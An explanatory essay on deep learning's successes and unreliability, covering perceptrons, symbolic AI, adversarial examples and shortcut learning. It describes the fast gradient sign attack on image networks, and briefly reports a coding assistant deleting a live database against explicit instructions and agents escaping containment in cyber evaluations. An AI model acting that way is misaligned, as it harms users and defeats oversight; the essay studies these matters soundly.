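# Deep Learning's Successes, Its Unreliability, and Whether the Combination Is Dangerous

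## Deep learning, reliability and the three claims

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs by training neural networks on examples. A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has an adjustable number called a weight. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the network makes fewer errors on the examples. Today's chatbots, image generators and protein-structure predictors are all made this way.

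Neural networks have passed many tests that critics expected them to fail, but they still make errors that their developers cannot foresee, explain or fully remove. People have drawn three rival conclusions: that deep learning does not really work, that it works but needs to be combined with an older, rule-based kind of AI, and that it works well enough for people to use it everywhere but is too unreliable to be safe. The argument has run since the 1950s, and much of it depends on what the parties mean by "work", "reliable" and "dangerous".

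### How a network comes by its rule

A single unit, or neuron (the name marks a loose resemblance to nerve cells), does very little. It multiplies each incoming number by the weight on that connection, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. With suitable weights, a large enough stack of these units can approximate any function from inputs to outputs. The title of the forum post *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* half-jokingly renames deep neural networks to emphasize that all of deep learning is curve-fitting.

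The weights come from training. In the textbook example, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses in his 2018 critique *Deep learning*, the inputs are images of handwritten digits, each labeled with its digit. The network guesses the digit in an image. A formula called the loss function turns the gap between guess and label into a single number, and a procedure called back-propagation calculates how that number would change if each weight moved slightly. Gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers choose some of the settings themselves, such as the learning rate, which, as the researcher Sohl-Dickstein explains, sets the size of each adjustment.

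A network with one weight shows the arithmetic. It computes w × x, with w starting at 2, and its only training example has an input of 3 and a correct answer of 9. Its output is 6, so its squared error is 9. The derivative of that error with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so a learning rate of 0.01 raises w by 0.18, to 2.18. The output becomes 6.54 and the squared error falls to about 6.05. After enough repetitions, w settles at 3. Training a large language model follows the same procedure with billions of weights and an enormous body of text.

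Training produces a rule for turning inputs into outputs that nobody wrote. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes how the early layers of an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Engineers do not specify these detectors. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that its researchers design the rules of training, not the behaviours that emerge from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that advanced AI threatens human survival, build on the same fact. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the product of training as "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a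 simple optimizer".

In symbolic AI, the older approach, people write the rules themselves, as logic programs or as expert systems, which are collections of if-then rules taken from human specialists. A medical rule might be "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, test for meningitis." A doctor can read that rule, object to it and change it. If it is wrong, it is wrong every time, and someone can find the error. But nobody managed to write good rules for recognising a face or a scrawled 3.

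We can inspect every weight in a trained network, but we can't simply read the rule from them because the weights don't come with meanings. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the paper behind OpenAI's article, reports that the neurons of ordinary language models activate in patterns that match no human concept. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a dense network approximates a much larger and sparser one, so each neuron has to serve several purposes.

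OpenAI's researchers trained small language models with most of the weights forced to zero, which leaves each neuron only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest part of a model that could still do a simple task. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in the programming language Python, where text that opens with a single quotation mark must end with a single one, and likewise for double marks. In the trained model, one neuron in an early layer detected that a quotation mark was present, and another detected whether it was single or double. In a much later layer, an attention step, the operation by which these models draw on earlier positions in a text, found the opening mark and copied its type to the end. This circuit still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

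So researchers can read a rule off a network, at least for quotation marks in a model built for the purpose. OpenAI acknowledges that its sparse models are much smaller than the leading ones and that large parts of them remain unexplained. According to the abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, making a model's weights sparser reduces its capability. Keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is also still a challenge, and the leading models have billions.

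### Capability and reliability

If nobody can check the rule by reading it, people can instead test what the system does. The usual test is to count how many tasks it gets right. This measures capability, meaning what the system can do at its best or on average. Reliability is a separate property that covers how consistently, robustly and predictably the system does what it can do, and how bad its failures are.

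Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants have had to be exact about reliability for decades. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed the standards in those fields and found four concerns that recur under different names.

- Consistency: the system gives the same outcome when someone runs the same task again. Aviation regulators require this of flight-critical software.
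- Robustness: performance holds up when the input or surroundings change in ways that should not matter, such as a rephrased request or a date in another format.
- Predictability: people, or the system itself, can tell when it is likely to fail. Part of this is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. Answers that come with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time.
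- Bounded severity: when the system fails, the damage stays within limits. Aviation certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

Average accuracy is not enough because it doesn't show where the errors fall. Suppose two systems each read 1,000 invoices and get 900 right, so a benchmark scores both at 90%. System A fails on every handwritten invoice, a tenth of the pile, and reads all the others correctly. System B's 100 errors can fall on any invoice, and they fall on different ones if the office runs the pile again.

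The office can use A tomorrow by sending the 100 handwritten invoices to a clerk and letting A read the other 900, which it does without errors. With B, the clerk doesn't know which invoices are wrong. Checking 300 at random will find about 30 of the 100 errors, and catching all of them means checking all 1,000 invoices, which saves the office little work. The gap widens if a job requires ten correct readings in a row. A completes every such job that contains no handwriting, while B completes about 35% of them (0.9¹⁰).

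If B's errors really are independent from one run to the next, the office can run it three times and take the majority answer, which is right at least 97.2% of the time. That still leaves up to 28 wrong invoices per thousand, in unknown places. It also doesn't help with a system that acts instead of answering, because a majority vote can't undo an action such as deleting a file. A better remedy would be for B to report low confidence on the invoices it gets wrong. The clerk could then treat B much like A, which is usable because somebody knows where its errors are.

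That knowledge can go out of date when the data a system receives in use differs from the data it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. Bengio and colleagues give the example of networks that misclassify images when the lighting or background changes. If a supplier introduces a new invoice layout, the office may be wrong about A's weak spots, and it couldn't tell this from the old 90% figure.

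A 90% success rate also doesn't show how much harm the errors do. An agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two agents that manage files, each successful on 80% of tasks. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents. They also address the objection that a sufficiently capable system would be reliable anyway, so capability and reliability don't need to be measured separately. This is true at 100% accuracy, but below that, two systems with the same score can differ as much as these two agents do.

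The classical engineering definition of reliability is stricter. It is the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that AI should meet a similar standard, and that a reliability claim means nothing without a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. All three exist for a jet engine. Rabanser and colleagues think the definition cannot yet be applied to an agent that may meet any web page or request, because the conditions are too open-ended, so they measure the four properties instead.

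Using "reliability" more loosely causes confusion. Bengio and colleagues define it as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends, so a system that simply gets more answers right counts as more reliable. They conclude that AI systems have generally become more reliable since January 2025. Rabanser and colleagues, who try to separate reliability from accuracy, find only small improvements over 24 months of model releases. Both findings may be true despite seeming contradictory, because the two groups define reliability differently.

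### The three claims

With these terms the three conclusions can take a form definite enough to be wrong.

- The sceptical claim: deep learning does not really work. Its test scores overstate what it does in use, and more data and computing power will not repair this.
- The hybrid claim: deep learning does part of what intelligence requires, and the rest needs symbolic methods.
- The hazard claim: deep learning works well enough for people to use it everywhere, and stays too unreliable for that use to be safe.

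*Does current AI represent a dead end?*, an article from BCS, the British professional body for computing, is a fair example of the sceptical claim. It argues that systems built on large neural networks have made responsible engineering harder. If the sceptics are right, impressive results should weaken when the questions are new, when the inputs drift away from the training data, or when someone has to bear the consequences of mistakes. Sustained success on problems that could not have been in the training data would be strong evidence against them, as would lasting use by people who bear the consequences of errors themselves.

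Marcus is the best-known advocate of the hybrid claim. He grants that networks are "remarkably good at learning input-output mappings" and wants them combined with symbolic parts such as a rule engine, a search program or a proof checker. Advocates predict that networks alone will keep making certain kinds of error however large they grow, and that hybrid systems will do better for the same effort. If networks stopped making those errors without symbolic help, that would be evidence against the claim. The claim could become unfalsifiable, because almost any modern product includes some conventional software and a determined advocate can call all of them hybrids. The fair test is to remove the symbolic parts and see whether performance collapses.

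The hazard claim comes mainly from David Chapman, a writer with a doctorate in AI. In *Better without AI*, he sets aside malevolent robots and worries that systems nobody understands are already making major social and cultural decisions. He predicts that use will spread faster than reliability improves, and that harm will occur in ordinary applications without malice or superintelligence. If either prediction is wrong, so is his claim. Evidence that systems meet the standard each use demands would refute it, as would evidence that people use unreliable systems only where errors do little harm or somebody checks the work.

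The hybrid and hazard claims are compatible. The sceptical and hazard claims look like opposites, but whether they conflict depends on what "work" means.

### Senses of "work" and "dangerous"

"It does not work" can mean that a system fails on average, that it fails unpredictably, or that the method behind it cannot lead to general intelligence, meaning competence across the whole range of tasks people can do. System B works on average but fails unpredictably. System A fails completely on handwriting but is still good office equipment. Neither fact is evidence about whether the method behind these systems could one day lead to general intelligence.

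Evidence against one of these meanings therefore doesn't refute the others, and much of the dispute consists of people switching between them. For example, a critic points to a court citation that a chatbot invented, which is a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. A defender replies with the chatbot's score on the bar exam. Each side thinks it has answered the other, but the citation shows unpredictable failure and the score shows good average performance. The show notes for *Artificial Neurons Considered Harmful, Part 2* (Arnold and Chapman, 2024), a podcast reading of a chapter by Chapman, switch meanings within a single sentence, describing neural networks as both "unfixably unreliable" and "inherently limited in capabilities". Chapman's larger argument depends on the systems being unreliable but not on their being limited, and it would be weaker if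 they were so limited that nobody wanted them.

Anecdotes are especially likely to lack the total needed to calculate an error rate. The software engineer Kyle Kingsbury, writing as aphyr (2026), reports that in early 2026 he still encountered falsehoods from language models nearly every day. His report is good evidence that such errors persist, but not of how often they occur, because nobody knows how many correct statements he saw on the same days. Pan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to incident reports in general, which help classify the causes of failure but cannot give a rate without a count of total use.

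"Dangerous" also has several senses, one of which is causing accidents in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions they were asked, and Rabanser and colleagues recall a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database against explicit instructions.

Misplaced trust can also cause harm, when someone acts on a wrong answer they had reason to believe. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, so he bought a full-price ticket. The airline's policy did not allow such claims, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to compensate him. Hallucinations have since become rarer, according to Bengio and colleagues, but no combination of methods yet makes systems reliable enough for critical uses. A system that is usually right may do more harm in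 this way than one that is often wrong, because people are more likely to rely on it.

The remaining sense is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. According to Bengio and colleagues, this requires systems to have the capabilities to undermine oversight, a propensity to use them, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, with some calling it implausible and others taking human extinction seriously. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control. By September, Pan and colleagues could cite cyber evaluations in which agents had escaped containment and affected real systems.

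More reliability would plainly reduce accidents, and calibrated confidence would help people decide when to trust an answer. But greater reliability would not clearly reduce the risk of losing control of a system. The central worry about loss of control is misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goal. Such an agent might well be more dangerous than an erratic one, because it would be less likely to bungle a long plan.

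## 1958 to 2011: neural networks are judged not to work

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt announced a learning machine called the perceptron, which he developed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo with money from the US Navy. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that machines like it could not do some very simple things. Neural networks were a minority pursuit within AI for most of the next four decades, and quite a few people wrongly thought this proof had settled whether they could work.

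### The perceptron

In Rosenblatt's design, a grid of light sensors sent signals through random wiring to a layer of association units. These drove a response unit that gave one of two answers, such as "square" or "circle". Only the strength of the association units' signals changed with experience. During training, the experimenter forced the right response to each figure, and the signals from the active units for that response grew stronger. A new square would tend to activate many of the same units as earlier squares, so the machine would usually respond correctly.

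Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units on each side, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly classify 92% of figures it had already seen and 85% of new ones. With unlimited training, both numbers would converge on 88.7%, and adding units would push them towards 100%. He reported that simulations on an IBM 704 computer had borne out the main predictions.

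He also claimed that the perceptron was about to become the first machine to perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". He said it could in principle read handwriting and respond to spoken commands, and might one day translate speech or describe other planets from aboard a spacecraft. In the same article, he warned that the theory was in its infancy and that practical applications were not close.

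The claims spread more widely than the warning. In July 1958 the Navy's Digital Computer Newsletter described the concept as "successfully demonstrated and proven", although the demonstration was a simulation and the pilot machine was still about a year away. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* recalls that the *New York Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" about what became a room-sized device with 400 light sensors. According to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, Rosenblatt said it would be possible to build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line.

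### Four inequalities

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) dismissed most of the writing on these machines as "without scientific value" and set out to find what the machines could compute. They defined a perceptron as a machine that weights and adds its evidence, as a modern unit does, but outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold, θ, and 0 otherwise.

The simplest problem that a single layer of this kind cannot solve is "exclusive or" (XOR). It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The weights w₁ and w₂ would have to satisfy four conditions, one for each possible pair of inputs.

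- Inputs 0 and 0, answer 0: 0 ≤ θ
- Inputs 1 and 0, answer 1: w₁ > θ
- Inputs 0 and 1, answer 1: w₂ > θ
- Inputs 1 and 1, answer 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least zero, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, but the last line requires the opposite. Training can't help, because it is a search for suitable weights and none exist.

The machine can compute XOR if an engineer adds a detector that fires only when both inputs are 1. The two inputs each get a weight of 1, the detector gets a weight of −2, and the threshold is ½. Minsky and Papert knew this, since the perceptrons they studied had a layer of such detectors, fixed in advance. Much of their book concerns how large a part of the picture each detector has to cover.

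Some problems require each detector to cover far too many points. One of Minsky and Papert's examples is deciding whether a figure is connected, or all in one piece. They drew a long figure in two pieces. Altering either end alone joins the pieces, but altering both ends leaves two pieces again. Suppose each detector covers a patch too small to include both ends. Altering either end alone must raise the total past the threshold. Altering both then raises the total by the sum of the two amounts, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is XOR again, with the ends of the figure as the inputs. Larger patches would require much more computation. Minsky and Papert showed that on a grid of 100 by 100 points, each detector would need to cover many hundreds of points.

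Minsky and Papert also made a looser claim, based on the experience of perhaps a hundred groups that had experimented with the machines. They judged that the machines coped with easy problems but soon got much worse as the problems became harder. Making the machines bigger or running them longer usually didn't help much. They had observed this in the machines of the 1960s but had not proved it. The claim has turned out to matter more than XOR because it amounts to a prediction about scale.

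### Hidden layers and back-propagation

The proof does not apply to networks with hidden layers, which are layers of adjustable units between input and output. Two hidden units of the modern kind are enough for XOR:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

When both inputs are 1, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 0. When only one input is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1. This isn't a deep discovery, since commenters on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an online history of the episode, recall working out a two-layer solution within minutes of hearing about the problem.

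In 1969, researchers lacked a good way to train hidden layers. Rosenblatt's methods adjusted only the last set of weights, where errors are easy to see. It was harder to work out which hidden units had caused a wrong answer. Minsky and Papert thought multilayer versions would prove sterile, though they said openly that this was an intuition. According to *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a teaching text on their book, the theorems were correct, but AI researchers' interpretation of them led the field to abandon neural networks almost completely for over a decade.

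*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. In a later paper, Olazaran argues that the "official" reading of the proofs arose as symbolic AI established itself and needed legitimacy. He works from the principle that technical superiority results from how a controversy is settled and so can't be the cause, which makes him unlikely to conclude that one side simply had the better argument. But he seems to be right about the official reading, since the proofs don't support it. Papert (1988) himself remarked on the fairy-tale role that the standard history gave him.

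In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that back-propagation could train hidden layers. Others, including Paul Werbos in his 1974 doctoral thesis, had found versions of the method earlier, but few people had noticed. The method needs smooth units instead of all-or-nothing thresholds, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves a threshold unit's output unchanged, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

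The rest is the chain rule from calculus. In the shortest possible two-layer network, a hidden unit computes h = w × x and the output is v × h. The derivative of the squared error with respect to the hidden weight w is

2 × (output − target) × v × x

This is the formula for a single weight with one new factor, v. The hidden weight is assigned a share of the error in proportion to how strongly its unit drives the output, and the same calculation extends backwards through any number of layers. Rosenblatt's followers could prove that a perceptron would eventually find the right weights if they existed. A network with hidden layers has no such guarantee, and may settle on weights that are only better than nearby alternatives.

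### John loves Mary

Trainable hidden layers answered the objection that networks couldn't compute enough, so critics raised other objections. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture", connectionism being the view that the mind works like a neural network. They began with a fact about people that they called systematicity: anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Phrases learned from a phrasebook are different, because a tourist may know how to ask for the station but not for a room.

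A symbolic theory easily explains systematicity, the fact that people who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". If a thought consists of separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, put together by a rule, then whoever has the symbols and the rule can build both thoughts. In a network, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued, one unit might stand for "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John", and nothing requires a network with the first unit to have the second. A designer could wire or train a network to have both, but could equally produce a network with only one, so the connectionist theory leaves systematicity as an accident. And if connectionists built networks with structured symbols inside, they would only have found a way to implement a symbolic system, as a silicon chip implements a program.

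Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist in the connectionist camp, replied that a thought can be a pattern across many units rather than a single unit, and that such patterns can have structure. In his scheme, each participant is a list of numbers, and so is each role (lover or beloved). Multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other binds a participant to a role. If John is (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1), and lover is (1, 0) and beloved is (0, 1), then John as lover is (1, 0, 0, 0) and Mary as beloved is (0, 0, 0, 1). "John loves Mary" is their sum, (1, 0, 0, 1), while "Mary loves John" is (0, 1, 1, 0). The same lists and the same operation produce both patterns, but the network never stores "John" as a separate symbol that a rule could move. Smolensky held that symbolic rules describe such a system approximately, much as Newton's laws approximately describe a quantum-mechanical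 world.

In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that parts which aren't really in the pattern can't cause anything, and that a network need not use Smolensky's scheme. The dispute depends on how strong an explanation systematicity requires. If the architecture has to guarantee systematicity, their second objection is reasonable, because Smolensky's scheme is only one of many possible designs. If it's enough that networks can learn to behave systematically, the question is experimental.

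### Copying a number

Gary Marcus ran some of those experiments, publishing them in 1998 and developing the argument in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He trained networks with one hidden layer on one of the simplest rules, the identity function, whose output is the same as its input. The inputs were binary numbers, and the training examples were all even, so they all ended in 0. The network learned to output 0110 for 0110 and 1010 for 1010, but when it was given the odd number 1111, it output 1110. People who see the same examples answer 1111.

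This follows from the training formula, in which the derivative for any weight has the number arriving along that connection as a factor. The last input was 0 in every example, so the weights leading from it kept their starting values. The last output was supposed to be 0 every time, so the network learned to keep it at 0. Learning to copy the other digits didn't help, because each output has its own weights.

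Marcus concluded more generally that a rule stated over variables, such as "output = x", applies at once to every x, while a multilayer network needs a large sample to approximate a universal relationship. He restated this argument in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018). Infants seemed to use such rules. In his laboratory, seven-month-olds who had listened to made-up sentences with the pattern "ga ti ga" could tell sentences like "wo fe wo" from ones with a different pattern, although every syllable was new.

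However, the network's answer was consistent with its training examples, which fit "copy the first three digits and write 0" exactly as well as "copy everything". People prefer the second rule, and engineers can give a network a similar preference by making every position share the same weights. Convolutional networks do this by reusing one small set of weights all over an image. Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, counts them as evidence for his view that some built-in structure makes learning more efficient, and he has always allowed that a network might implement operations over variables. So the experiment is evidence against a particular kind of network trained in a particular way, and less clearly against networks in general. Today's language models copy unfamiliar strings of digits without trouble, but distribution shift, of which the network's error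 was a small example, remains a problem.

### What the rules achieved

Systems made entirely of symbols did very well for a while, and neural networks had no comparable successes. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. In a 1979 evaluation, outside specialists who didn't know which prescriptions came from the program rated its choices at least as highly as those of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty. In the 1980s the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed, and estimates of the savings ran to tens of millions of dollars a year.

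But expert systems were brittle. They worked well within their subject and failed absurdly just outside it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of symbolic AI, pointed out in 1984 that MYCIN would treat cholera with two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration long before that. MYCIN had no rules about death or about patients as living things, and it couldn't detect when a case lay beyond its rules. Expert systems were also hard to maintain. XCON's staff had to keep rewriting its rules as the company's products changed. Business enthusiasm for expert systems faded by the end of the 1980s.

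Douglas Lenat thought more rules would cure brittleness. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, in statements such as "people can't be in two places at once" and "water runs downhill." He expected that once Cyc had enough of these statements, it could learn the rest by reading. In 1995 he reported that about a hundred person-years of work had produced roughly a million of them. Cyc found some government and commercial customers, and Lenat worked on it until his death in 2023, but it never became able to learn the rest by itself. There was no obvious end to the common sense that had to be written down, and the statements often held only in some contexts, which then had to be described too.

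Marcus defends symbols by pointing out that nearly all the world's software consists of them. This is true and important, but a web browser runs on rules that programmers know how to write, whereas Cyc was difficult because it required knowledge that nobody knew how to write down completely.

### The view from 2011

By 2011 informed people had good reason to think that neural networks worked for some things. Networks had read handwritten digits on bank cheques and played backgammon at close to the level of the best humans. Those networks were small, with roughly tens of thousands of weights, and for many classification tasks researchers preferred other statistical methods that were easier to train. It was reasonable to expect networks to remain useful for perception and to doubt that they would ever handle language or reasoning, though nobody had proved that they couldn't.

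Some of the objections concerned capability, and others concerned reliability or robustness. The XOR objection was about capability, and it applied to a type of machine that researchers had since replaced. The claim that networks get worse as problems get harder was also about capability. It was still open in 2011, because nobody had yet trained networks at anything like the scale that became routine after the image-recognition result of 2012. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a guarantee, which is closer to a demand for reliability. A network that handled "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" correctly a million times would not have satisfied them. Marcus presented his experiment as showing something that networks couldn't learn, but it also showed a failure of robustness. The errors were fairly predictable, since anyone who knew that the training numbers were all even could have said where they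 would fall.

The people who first complained of brittleness were describing the unreliability of symbolic AI. MYCIN's rules were readable, but it would still have let the cholera patient die because it couldn't recognise a case it wasn't built for. In 2011 neither symbolic AI nor neural networks had a general solution to this problem.

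## 2012 to 2019: success in vision and games, with unexpected errors

In 2012 a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in 2016 a program built on neural networks beat one of the world's best Go players. These results largely settled whether much larger networks could handle much harder problems, which was still an open question in 2011. But researchers soon found that the kind of network that won the image contest also made errors no person would make, and that good test scores did not reveal these errors.

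### ImageNet and AlphaGo

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Its yearly contest gave entrants about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, as training examples. A program could offer five categories for each test image, and it made an error if none was right. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Their basic design had 60 million weights, and training it took five to six days on two graphics cards.

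In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the Toronto group recalled that most vision researchers had believed people had to design a vision system by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task, and that examples and labels alone would never be enough. A leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into design. The Toronto result also counted against Minsky and Papert's judgement that bigger machines usually didn't help much. The group expected its results to improve just with faster chips and more data, and was largely right, although better designs helped too. By 2015 the winning error rate was below 4%, compared with roughly 5% for a person who had practised the task.

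Google Research's *AlphaGo* explains that Go has more than a googol (10¹⁰⁰) times as many possibilities to search as chess, so a program can't try every sequence of moves. It also says that experts expected to wait at least another ten years for a program that could beat an elite professional. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, was a hybrid system that combined a conventional search program with one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* reports that it beat the European champion 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Lee later called such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated", according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023).

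Lee won the fourth game after playing an unexpected move in the centre of the board. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79, but its estimate of its chances of winning didn't drop until about move 87. It played badly for several moves while that estimate still had it ahead.

### Adversarial examples

By then researchers knew of a stranger kind of error in image networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choice. They succeeded with every image they tried, and the changes were hard or impossible to see. One network labelled a whole series of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" after such changes. The paper called the altered images adversarial examples.

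Random changes do far less damage than adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still labeled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes a sixteenth of that size made it mislabel all of them. Many adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, so they couldn't be accidents of a single training run. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that almost every image has "pockets" of errors close to it that random sampling is very unlikely to hit.

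A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation. It starts from the weighted sum that each unit computes. Suppose an attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by a small amount ε, and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change then pushes the total in the same direction, and the total moves by

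shift = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and a change of 0.01 to each input, the shift is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, nobody would notice a change of 0.01, but a shift of 10 can easily reverse a decision. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the pushes would cancel. The typical shift would then grow only with the square root of the number of inputs, to 0.01 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.1, a hundred times less.

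A whole network isn't a single weighted sum, but engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack designed for linear models to work on deep networks as well:

altered input = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the loss, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value rose slightly. The attacker uses only the plus or minus sign of each entry, so this is called the fast gradient sign method. Back-propagation computes the gradient with little computation. Unlike training, the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels, in the direction that raises the loss. In the best-known example, a network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, after changes about as small as an ordinary image file can record.

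The changes to handwritten digits were larger but left the digits readable. A network that normally made about 1% errors got 89.4% of the altered images wrong. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%, so its confidence was no help in finding them. The error rate of a purely linear model for telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that blaming deep networks in particular was somewhat misguided because, unlike simple linear models, they can at least represent a function that resists such changes.

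Getting a network to learn such a function is harder. The obvious method is adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training examples. It cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. The improvement was also specific to the attack. Other researchers soon found that attacks made of several small steps fooled networks trained only against attacks made of one large step.

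### Shortcuts and equal scores

A network can learn the wrong thing even when nobody attacks it. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues published a study of networks that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained one on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. Its score was the probability that it would rank a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

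The researchers then trained networks to identify where an image came from, and the networks were right more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right. Knowing the source helps predict pneumonia when the disease is about thirty times as common in one place as in the other. A rule that ranked images only by hospital would have scored 0.861 on the first test, higher than the network's score in Indiana.

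This is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a clue that predicts the answer in its training data but is unrelated to the intended task. Gradient descent worked as designed, because using the hospital as a clue lowered the loss. The ordinary test couldn't reveal the problem because its images came from the same two places and offered the same clue.

Sometimes the data fit a wrong rule as well as the right one. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, called this underspecification in a 2020 paper. One of their examples is an epidemic, in which early infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. A model with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per day and a model with rates of 0.5 and 0.3 both predict growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the first weeks of case counts equally well, and fitting those counts more skilfully can't show which model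 is right. The first predicts that about 94% of the population will eventually catch the disease, and the second about 68%.

Deep networks have millions of weights, so there is much more room for this. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image networks that were identical except for the random numbers used in training, such as the starting values of the weights. The networks scored almost the same on the standard test, but their scores on pixelated versions of the images varied many times more. The group also found that models for detecting eye disease that scored the same on the standard test scored differently on pictures from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

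A hospital that buys one of these models therefore can't tell from the test score how the model will behave in use, and the maker may not know either. D'Amour and colleagues recommended stress tests for the conditions a model will meet in use. This is good advice, but the tests only catch failures under conditions that somebody thought to test.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

An optimist could reply that image networks of the 2010s just weren't good enough yet. Go programs are a fair test of this reply because they are far better than people at their whole task. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) gives further reasons to expect Go programs to be robust. An attacker can make only legal moves, and the programs learn by playing against an opponent who is trying to beat them.

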